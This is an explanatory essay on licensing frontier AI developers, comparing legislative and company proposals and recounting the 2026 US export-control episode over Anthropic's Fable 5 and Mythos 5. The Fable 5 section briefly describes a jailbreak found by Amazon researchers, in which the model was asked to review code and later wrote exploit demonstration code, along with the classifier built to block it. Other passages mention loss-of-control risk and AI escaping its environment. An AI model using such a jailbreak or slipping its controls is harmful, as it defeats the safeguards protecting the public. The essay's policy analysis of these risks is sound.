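# Licensing frontier AI developers, and why approval and oversight weaken

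## What does it mean to license a developer, and what can go wrong?

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The holder must meet conditions to keep it, and the authority can suspend or revoke it. Governments license banks, airlines, power stations and drug manufacturers, and researchers and legislators have proposed licensing the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for this in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wrote that a licence requires a developer to show beforehand that it meets a safety standard, whereas penalties come after a breach. They wanted to reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, and worried that applying it to the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

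Much then depends on the licensing body, which grants, supervises and withdraws licences. It can approve a company that is unfit to hold a licence or reject one that is fit. It can also license the right companies and then slowly stop checking on them. Older regulated industries can help show whether such bodies tend to become lenient when a government wants growth or favours particular companies.

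### Which companies

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that has trained one or begun to. Because compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is easier to measure than capability, several legislatures use it to set legal thresholds. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. This includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A second threshold, $500 million in annual revenue, identifies "large" frontier developers, which have heavier duties. California uses the same two thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The European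 Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for models that pose "systemic risks", according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development.

Compute is a crude measure. Anderljung and colleagues proposed it as a first filter and warned that better data or algorithms can produce a leading model with less of it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reject it for their own purposes. They count a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best, because capability bears more directly on risk. This definition works well for examining a company whose models already exist, but badly for a licence required before training, because developers have to plan their compute in advance but can't test a model until it exists.

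Few companies can pay for training on this scale. Epoch AI estimates that even the five most resource-rich developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. The number of firms above 10^26 may differ from five, and a fixed threshold will cover more firms as computing gets cheaper. Still, a body licensing frontier developers would have few enough licence holders to know each by name, unlike one that licenses nurses or restaurants.

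### Licence, registration, certification, audit

The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) sorts the types of occupational regulation in American states by whether a person may practise without the credential and whether anybody checks the person's training first. The same two criteria work for companies and extend to disclosure and audit.

| Instrument | May the firm operate without it? | Who judges its fitness first? |
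|---|---|---|
| Licence | No | A public authority, which can refuse |
| Registration | No | Nobody; the firm supplies its details |
| Disclosure duty | Yes, at the risk of a penalty | Nobody; readers judge what the firm publishes |
| Voluntary certification | Yes, but without the title | A state or industry body |
| Audit | Depends on the law or contract behind it | An examiner, who reports but does not permit |

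A scheme's name is a poor guide to which of these it is. In the United States, a "certified nurse aide" cannot do certain work in a nursing home without the certificate, so the National Governors Association classes it as a licence. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute that governs how US agencies make decisions, uses the term more broadly, counting permits, charters and even registrations as licences. The narrower sense is more useful here, in which an authority licenses an activity only if it can refuse permission before the activity begins.

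By that test, New York's new regime is registration plus disclosure. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, large developers must register with the state, publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer may publish its report on a new model when it releases the model, and none of the duties National Law Review lists requires it to wait for the state's consent. California relies on disclosure too, and gives developers 15 days to report incidents. Illinois also requires independent audits from the start of 2027.

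An audit can go much deeper than a disclosure. Brundage and colleagues divide auditing into verification, which confirms that a specific claim is true (such as how much compute a training run used), and evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it. Their frontier audit does both, using non-public information. But audits "produce reports, not licenses", as *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) puts it, and a company can pass one and still use its system unlawfully. A good report serves as a permission only when a law makes it a condition of operating.

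A notification rule can also develop into an approval requirement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a possible path in which companies first notify the government of a planned training run, later have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually might need approval before they start. Until approval is required, officials can read what companies submit and object, but companies don't need their consent.

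Nebraska's code, which the Governors Association quotes, lists conditions under which an occupation should require a full licence. The potential harm to the public must be great enough, practitioners must work too independently to be closely supervised, the activity must be easy to distinguish from others, and it must not consist mainly of things that anyone is free to do. Frontier AI development plausibly meets the conditions on harm and independence, but it is harder to distinguish from other activities, as the argument over compute suggests.

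### The company, the model or the examiner

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has proposed licensing AI companies themselves. Under her National AI Charter Act, a framework not yet introduced as a bill, AI companies valued at $1 billion or more could operate only with the consent of Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The plan is modeled on the oversight of national banks. It would also license products, since high-risk systems would need separate approval before release. It does not define "AI company", so it is unclear which businesses would need a charter.

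Approving each product separately is the more familiar arrangement, used for medicines. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) call this approval regulation: the maker must demonstrate through testing and analysis that a product is safe before a regulator clears it for development or sale. For AI, they consider requiring approval for training, for releasing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for providing access through a developer's servers. Their precedents divide approval in different ways. US aviation authorities certify an aircraft's design and separately authorize its manufacture. Drugs go through preclinical and clinical stages before the regulator reviews them. A nuclear plant needs a construction permit and then an operating licence. In 2026, the US also approved frontier models one release at a time.

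The government can also license the organisations that examine developers. The Frontier Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let a new under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess AI companies, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. A private body of this kind is called an independent verification organization, or IVO. Brundage and colleagues want a similar system, in which auditors are accredited and an "auditor of auditors" can revoke their accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed in the United States.

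The choice of what to license determines what the licensing body can examine. If it licenses only releases, it may never examine a model that the developer uses in-house or that someone steals before launch. Anderljung and colleagues argue for development licences partly for this reason. A company licence covers security and management but provides little evidence about whether the company's next model is safe. If the government licenses examiners, it needs fewer specialists of its own, but one bad decision about an examiner can affect every developer that examiner passes.

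### From application to revocation

To get a licence, a developer must first meet entry criteria. For a frontier developer, Anderljung and colleagues suggest adequate protection against theft of the model, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. Criteria like these usually become conditions that the developer must keep meeting for as long as it holds the licence.

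To check whether a developer is meeting the conditions of its license, the licensing body may inspect it, demand reports or send in auditors. This monitoring is unusually demanding for AI because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend combining periodic in-depth reviews with automated checks, and conducting new reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

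Under Jayapal's framework, a developer would then have to renew its licence every ten years. Large language models have been sold commercially for less time than that, so the regulator would have to rely mostly on monitoring between renewals. Under the licensing section of the US Administrative Procedure Act, a company that holds a licence for a continuing activity and applies for renewal properly and on time keeps its old licence until the agency decides. When the agency is slow, existing licence holders can therefore keep operating while new applicants wait.

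When a licence holder breaks the conditions, the licensing body can fine the holder, publicise the breach, or narrow, suspend or revoke the licence. Revocation is slow by design, because the agency must first give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to put matters right, unless the breach was wilful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action. Governments can also have the power to stop a company without licensing it. Under the Frontier Act, as WLRN describes it, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk".

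### Two errors

A false approval is a licence given to an unfit applicant or an unsafe product, as when a restaurant inspector lets a dirty kitchen open. If she rejects a clean kitchen, or leaves its application unanswered for a year, that is a false refusal.

If the dirty kitchen poisons forty guests, the victims can be identified and the approval traced to the inspector who signed it. The harm is harder to see when the clean kitchen never opens. The people who would have eaten there do not know what they missed, and the cook, who does know, has an obvious interest in complaining. Such losses tend to show up only in the aggregate. The Canadian Future Skills Centre's *Occupational licensing*, a summary of a framework for US policymakers, lists higher prices, fewer job opportunities and difficulty in moving between states among the costs of the American system, but does not list individual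 refused applicants.

The contrast has limits. A false approval shows only if something goes wrong, and a dirty kitchen can go years without making anyone ill, during which the inspector's decision looks sound. Some false refusals in frontier AI would also be visible. If a leading developer failed to get its licence, the public would soon hear about it, because the developer would have money, lawyers and millions of waiting users. Unnoticed refusals would more likely affect small entrants, some of whom would see the cost of compliance and never apply. Safety research might also be lost unnoticed, since Anderljung and colleagues fear that heavy rules could hold back work on making AI reliable.

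How strict a licensing body should be depends on how much harm results from approving an unfit developer, how much results from refusing a fit one, and how many applicants are unfit. But officials may expect blame only for approving unfit developers, and that incentive, considered alone, would lead them to refuse too many applicants. The argument that they will be too lenient depends on other pressures, most of which act slowly.

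### Drift, capture and the growth mandate

Approval drift is a gradual fall in the standard an applicant must meet, without anyone deciding to lower it. For example, a kitchen inspector in her first year refuses a kitchen because it has no separate sink for raw meat. In her third year, she passes one because the owner promises to fit the sink by Christmas. By her sixth year, she routinely accepts such promises, and new colleagues learn to do the same.

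Monitoring drift is a gradual fall, after a licence is granted, in how often, how deeply or how independently the licensing body checks the licence holder. For example, a restaurant inspector who used to arrive unannounced twice a year might start coming once a year and telephoning ahead. After a while the chef fills in the form himself and she signs it, though the file is as thick as before.

Perhaps the mayor has told her that the town needs twenty new restaurants by summer. That is a growth mandate, a legal or political instruction to a regulator to promote the industry it licenses or to consider that industry's growth. Or perhaps, without any instruction, she has come to serve the owners instead of the diners, which is capture. She may be hoping for a job with the largest chain in town, or she may know nothing about refrigeration except what the chain's engineers have told her. For AI,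 Anderljung and colleagues single out this lack of expertise, which raises the risk of capture because the firms know more than the regulator.

A growth mandate can be open and legitimate, since voters may want more restaurants, and capture need not involve bad faith. Either can cause drift, as can a shortage of inspectors or many years in which nobody falls ill. Some changes look like drift but aren't. If the town council votes in public that one sink is enough, it has changed the policy, and opponents can fight it at the next election. If the inspector visits clean kitchens less often to spend more time in dirty ones, the number of inspections may fall while diners get safer.

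## What would a frontier AI developer have to show to get a licence?

Anderljung and colleagues described two licences. A deployment licence would let a company that met a set of safety standards release a new model widely. A development licence would come before training. Governments rarely require permission for research, but the United States does for some research that can hurt people before there is a product to sell. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone tests them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, assess their security and accept inspections.

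The safety standards they suggest are mostly procedural. A developer would assess each model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, follow a fixed protocol when deciding whether to release it, and reassess it when new information came in. Later proposals add detail, but many drop the licence.

### Proposals that let the government refuse

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework in 2023. According to the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, it would apply to companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. An independent oversight body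 could audit applicants. However, the licensing paragraph sets no results that the programmes must achieve, so a company could have all four and still build a dangerous model.

ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants much tighter control. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require developers to get a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and to submit plans for reducing risk and for shutting a system down. Data centres and cloud companies with a capacity above 10^17 operations per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and identify their customers. Anyone building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless what they built made the model significantly more capable.

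The threshold for data centres is low compared with the one for training. A centre at the threshold of 10^17 operations per second would need 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to train a model that takes 10^25 operations. Many centres that could not train a frontier model alone would therefore need a licence, though several together could train one.

ControlAI would also ban outright any AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, escapes its designated environment or improves other AI systems. Nobody could develop a system without a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If a developer broke one of these bans, the regulator could take away its licence, delete its systems and pursue it criminally. The ban on AI improving other AI might already disqualify OpenAI, because its *Democratic Governance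 of Frontier AI* (2026) reports early signs that today's systems are speeding up AI development.

Two 2024 papers consider approval regulation for AI. *Certified Safe* describes a scheme in which a developer needs approval before large-scale training and again before deployment. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that approval regulation would transfer easily to AI, because the product to be approved is hard to define, the possible harms are too uncertain for anyone to assign probabilities to them, and several parties share in building and using each system.

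In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also worry about how to define the product. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, combine it with others or connect it to new software, and a regulator that approves models has to decide which changes need a new approval. They would attach legal duties to the company instead, for example to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare frontier developers with banks, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, whereas a manufacturer can rarely make a drug riskier after shipping it. They take no position on what covered companies should have to do, but mention possibilities from simple disclosure to the operating licences and continuous inspections that nuclear plants face.

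### Proposals that let the developer decide

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate that September, is weaker than their 2023 framework. The Department of Energy would test advanced systems for weaponization and loss-of-control risks before deployment, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. As the bill-tracking site Congress Docket summarises it, developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not deploy a system otherwise. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. On that summary, the bill makes deployment conditional only on cooperation, so a developer that hands everything over has complied even if the tests go badly. A draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office also combines an evaluation program with an obligation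 to participate.

OpenAI's proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the model. If it missed a statutory deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in a commentary of the same title, observes that the requirement would therefore bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

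In the same month, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that includes options for blocking a model. An agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports, if the outside evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines or prohibit further deployments until the developer corrected the violation. Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to go to court or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under that last restraint, an agency that distrusted a favourable evaluation would have to find fault with the evaluator or the evaluator's access, even if its real concern was the model.

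*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that the government set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and examine each developer from the outset. A developer would not need permission to start, but if there is a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, it should stop further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. This would give officials some of the power of a licensing body. Senior officials could also order an emergency halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

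| Proposal | Trigger | Licensed activity | Entry criteria | Who decides | Monitoring | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Potentially dangerous general-purpose models, with compute as a first filter | Deployment, possibly development | Safety standards; for development, security and risk assessment | Government | Reports, site visits, audits | Fines, publicity, revocation |
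| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Sophisticated general-purpose or high-risk models | Developing such models | Risk, testing, data and incident programmes | Independent oversight body | Audits, incident reports | Enforcement, perhaps shared with state attorneys general |
| ControlAI | 10^25 operations; data centres above 10^17 per second | Training, supplying compute, building applications | Risk and shutdown plans; customer checks for data centres | National AI regulator | Before, during and after development | Loss of licence, deletion, prosecution |
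| Risk Evaluation Act | "Advanced" AI systems | None | Taking part in tests, supplying material on request | Developer, once it has cooperated | Federal testing program | At least $1 million a day |
| OpenAI | The most capable models, threshold unspecified | None | CAISI evaluation before release | Developer | Annual audit, periodic technical assessment | "Enforceable consequences", unspecified |
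| Anthropic | Over 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | None | Published framework, tests, outside evaluation | Developer, unless an agency or court intervenes | Risk report every six months | Fines scaled to revenue; possible ban on further models |
| ARI | 10^26 operations and $100 million a year on training | None | Framework that meets federal minimum standards | Developer, subject to government halt | Continuous government examination | Penalties, emergency halt |

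### How an examiner could test the criteria

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so most of the proposals ask for security. Anthropic wants a programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise", covering the weights, the training infrastructure and the people with access. That wording is too vague for an inspector to fail an applicant. A licensing body could set a testable standard by specifying the attacker a developer must withstand. For instance, it could hire a team, give it a budget and six months, place one member inside the company with an ordinary employee's access, and refuse the licence if the team got the weights out. Anthropic's proposal would require regular simulated attacks, but the developer would arrange them and tell the government only the categories of findings and the progress on repairs. Attacks run by government agencies would be left to later trials.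 Even a demanding test would not show that a developer could stop a foreign intelligence service, which has more money and patience than a hired team.

A safety framework is a company's account of the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. ARI would require each framework to explain why its tests are sufficient, set thresholds at which the developer must respond, and state when the developer will notify the authorities. ARI distinguishes compliance (the developer follows its framework) from adequacy (the framework is good enough). An examiner can check compliance by choosing a past release, obtaining the test records and finding out what the company did when the model crossed a threshold. Independent tests might also reveal that the company missed or ignored a threshold.

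Adequacy is the requirement a company could most easily satisfy on paper. Suppose its framework promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model gives "meaningful" help to someone making a biological weapon. Tests show that the model gives some help, but the company judges that the help is not meaningful and releases the model in full compliance. If the framework had named the test, the score and the safeguard, an examiner could repeat the test and disagree. Khan finds this gap in OpenAI's plan, where the developer writes its own framework and chooses what to redact from its public reports. The annual auditor checks whether the developer followed that framework, so a company that promises little will pass easily.

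In a safety case, the developer must argue that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, not just describe its own rules. Examiners can test that argument by trying to refute it. If a developer claims that its model cannot help a novice produce a pathogen, examiners could rerun the tests with new questions, remove the safeguards, or give the model better tools. They could also give the same file to two teams and see whether both reach the same conclusion. Anthropic sets a similar standard for its public risk reports, whose readers should reach roughly the same judgement as they would with all the company's information.

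The science may not support a confident verdict on a safety case. Khan notes that even cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods, and that the gap is widest for loss of control and for AI that improves itself. A developer could submit a long, well-organised safety case on those two risks that nobody knew how to assess. A sound case that covers only the model can also go out of date as quickly as an audit, because safety usually depends on the surrounding systems, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue.

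The fitness of managers gets much less attention. Bank regulators in many countries examine the competence and honesty of directors before they take office, but none of the proposals in the table includes such a check. Anthropic and ARI would have developers name an officer responsible for the safety framework, but a developer could meet that requirement by putting a name on a form. To learn whether the officer has any authority, an examiner could ask when she has delayed a release, then speak to the engineers who wanted to go ahead. The licensing body could also look at an applicant's past statements to regulators. Anderljung and colleagues mention that US securities regulators can bar people from serving as directors of listed companies, which stops a dishonest manager from moving to another one.

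No proposal in the table requires financial backing either. The spending thresholds apply to large companies, but a company can spend heavily and still be unable to pay for damage. OpenAI and ARI both want developers to remain liable for harm, but a judgment against an insolvent company is worth little. A licensing body could easily verify an insurance policy or a bond, but it would struggle to choose the amount. California's SB 1047, a frontier AI bill vetoed by the governor in 2024, counted damage above $500 million as a "critical harm", according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. The richest developers could afford a bond of that size, but many new ones could not, and it would cover very little of the cost of a pandemic.

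### When developers revise their own promises

ARI claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that, in the past two years, all three leading developers have retreated from safety promises they had made or found ways around them. It does not name the instances there, though it identifies the developers elsewhere as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If ARI is right, a licence that only required a developer to follow its published framework would do little to constrain it, because the developer could change the framework.

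The companies' documents support much of the charge. An edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, compared these policies, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's and version 2 of OpenAI's. It noted that developers may update their policies as they learn more, so a newer version is not necessarily weaker. But Anthropic's version 3.0, in effect since February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so OpenAI could relax its standards without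 breaking the framework. The charge against Google is harder to assess without a named instance.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, similarly found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments as their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* relays one explanation, which is that the investors and computing companies behind billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate promises that reduce returns. Some revisions are also reasonable, because a rule written in 2023 may test for the wrong danger in 2026.

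A licensing body could allow for both by making a dated version of the framework a condition of the licence and requiring its consent for any change. Anthropic would only require a developer to describe its process for making changes. ARI would stop the federal minimum from falling below a level already set, but would let technical requirements relax if safety research justified it and the public's margin of safety did not shrink. An official would still have to judge whether a replacement safeguard is as strong as the old one, and the company will usually know more about the safeguard than the official does.

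### Incumbents and open models

Large companies can afford licences that small ones cannot, so they may welcome rules that keep rivals out. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for the government to have power to block dangerous AI, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that he would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance. The suspicion also has older grounds, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all employed contributors to the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The contributors accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggested subsidies to reduce compliance costs for smaller organisations.

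The usual way to protect small companies is to set high thresholds. A start-up that spends $20 million on training would fall below both the limits in ARI's plan and the billion-dollar trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. But thresholds protect a small company only until it becomes a serious competitor. Khan compares the audit and evaluation requirements in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. At that point, who pays for the audits and evaluations matters more than where the threshold is set. If the government ran and paid for the first examination, a new entrant would need less capital, though established developers would still have more experience of passing.

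Several licence conditions assume that the developer keeps control of its model, but developers of open-weight models publish weights that anyone can download and run. They cannot protect published weights, or withdraw a model from thousands of private computers when a regulator suspends their licence. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by applying its security requirement only to unreleased weights. A licensing body could likewise drop the security condition once weights are published and focus on whether to allow their release. It could test the model with its safeguards removed, because users can remove them.

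This would make openness possible but riskier for the applicant, because the licensing body could not correct a mistaken approval by revoking the licence. The body would therefore have reason to demand more evidence from an open developer than from a closed one with the same model. Under ControlAI's plan, people who adapt a licensed open model would also need application licences, although many would qualify for automatic approval. A national licence would do little about models published abroad. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that restrictions on the use and possession of powerful models would work without intensive cooperation between governments, and fear that attempting them would threaten personal liberty.

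### Ageing thresholds and the US Constitution

Changes in training methods have already made compute thresholds less reliable. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was a small model trained to reason before answering. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047. Such models also perform better with more time to reason about a question, which adds nothing to their training compute.

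How to count the computation used to train a model is open to argument. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and developers use models to generate training data for other models. Lawmakers have to specify whether the computation for repeated work and generated data counts, and a developer near the limit has an incentive to choose the lower figure.

Anthropic would review the criteria at least once a year, and ARI would review its compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually define frontier models by capability. Regular review helps, but officials cannot rewrite a binding rule whenever a new model appears because, as Khan notes, US administrative law requires public notice, comment and reasons for each change. Spending thresholds should need fewer changes, because companies' budgets shift more slowly than training methods, but they could miss dangerous models if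 these become cheap to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, regulating the largest spenders would still be necessary but might not be enough.

An American developer could also challenge the licence requirement in court. The First Amendment gives strong protection against prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking or publishing. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel treated encryption source code as speech and ruled against the government's export licensing rules for it. The court later withdrew the opinion, so the case settles little. Courts might treat model weights differently from source code, because people do not write weights or read them to learn what someone thinks. Open-weight developers would probably have the stronger claim because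 they publish their weights, while training a model in private seems closer to manufacturing than to publishing.

The Constitution allows some licensing even of activity that is clearly speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, with prompt review by a judge. ARI's emergency order is similar because the government must go to court within 72 hours and produce substantial evidence of severe harm. A training licence would be easier to challenge in court if the applicant had to prove safety and the government had no deadline to decide.

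Developers could also argue that Congress had given an agency too much power with too little guidance. ARI tries to answer this objection by tying the agency's standards, emergency orders and enforcement to criteria in the statute. Detailed criteria give courts something to check the agency's decisions against and make it harder for officials to favour a particular company. But Congress would have to amend the criteria when the technology changed, and until it did, a developer could meet them all with a model whose dangers the drafters had not foreseen.

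## How did the United States come to approve frontier model releases in 2026?

In June 2026, before Congress had passed any licensing law for AI developers, the US government began deciding who could use new frontier models. Officials first barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models through an export control, a rule that restricts what American companies may send or show to foreigners. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models worldwide. Two weeks later, officials persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of its newest model to about 20 companies. Both developers opened access to the general public after further government testing.

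### The executive order

The pressure for a review began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). On June 2, he signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409.

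Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests are classified. A developer can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the date it plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Fortune (2026) described this as access before "broader release", but the order sets no period for any public release after the partners get the model.

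Axios' *AI+ Government* pointed out that the order gives no role to CAISI, which had tested models since the Biden administration. CAISI still tested both companies' models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Officials can't use section 3 as their authority for such a requirement, but the clause doesn't ban licensing under whatever powers they have in other laws. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit scheme without a statute anyway. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department turned to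 a statute that Congress had passed in 2018 for a different purpose.

### A licence requirement by letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was meant for the public and has strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

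At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company had to apply for a licence before giving any "foreign person" anywhere in the world access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprinted a Bloomberg report. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

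Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department usually controls exports through published rules and lists of goods. This kind of letter instead lets it confidentially tell a single company that a particular transaction now requires a licence, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The letter could apply to users inside the United States because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as exporting it to that person's home country.

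Using an AI model probably does not count as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations, and it wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself "release" it. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such access. Lutnick also restricted access for foreigners from every country by relying on a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

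The department could reply that access to a model might transfer some of the technology, because a foreign company can put a huge number of questions to the model and train its own on the answers, a practice that Anthropic itself has complained about. Rozenshtein suggests that an individual answer could also be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build something the regulations cover, such as software for cyberattacks. But the Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous answers.

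### Was Fable 5 dangerous?

Reuters reported that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries of concern would use the models. Bloomberg, which had also seen the letter, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right if Lutnick named a risk but offered no evidence that these models created it.

The public argument was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found one for Fable 5. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Sacks also said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's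 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the model had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, and argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government held every company to this standard.

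On June 30, Anthropic disclosed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, a detail Anthropic had left out of its first statement. The company said every other model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and Amazon's report is not public. However, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

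If Anthropic is right, the government made a false refusal that kept a safe product from its users for almost three weeks. Sacks's account would mean that the government had probably made a false approval earlier, since officials had reportedly tested Fable 5 and let Anthropic release it. Amazon's report could have given officials good reason to change their minds within three days, but outsiders would need the technical evidence to judge whether it did. Four House members, two from each party, requested that evidence in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

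### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15. The company had strong reasons to settle quickly, because it had just filed confidentially to go public after investors valued it at more than $900 billion.

On June 26, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for some users of Mythos 5. Organisations on an attached list could use it, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained under the full restrictions.

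The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that highly of the old safeguards, its tests do not explain why the department restricted the model.

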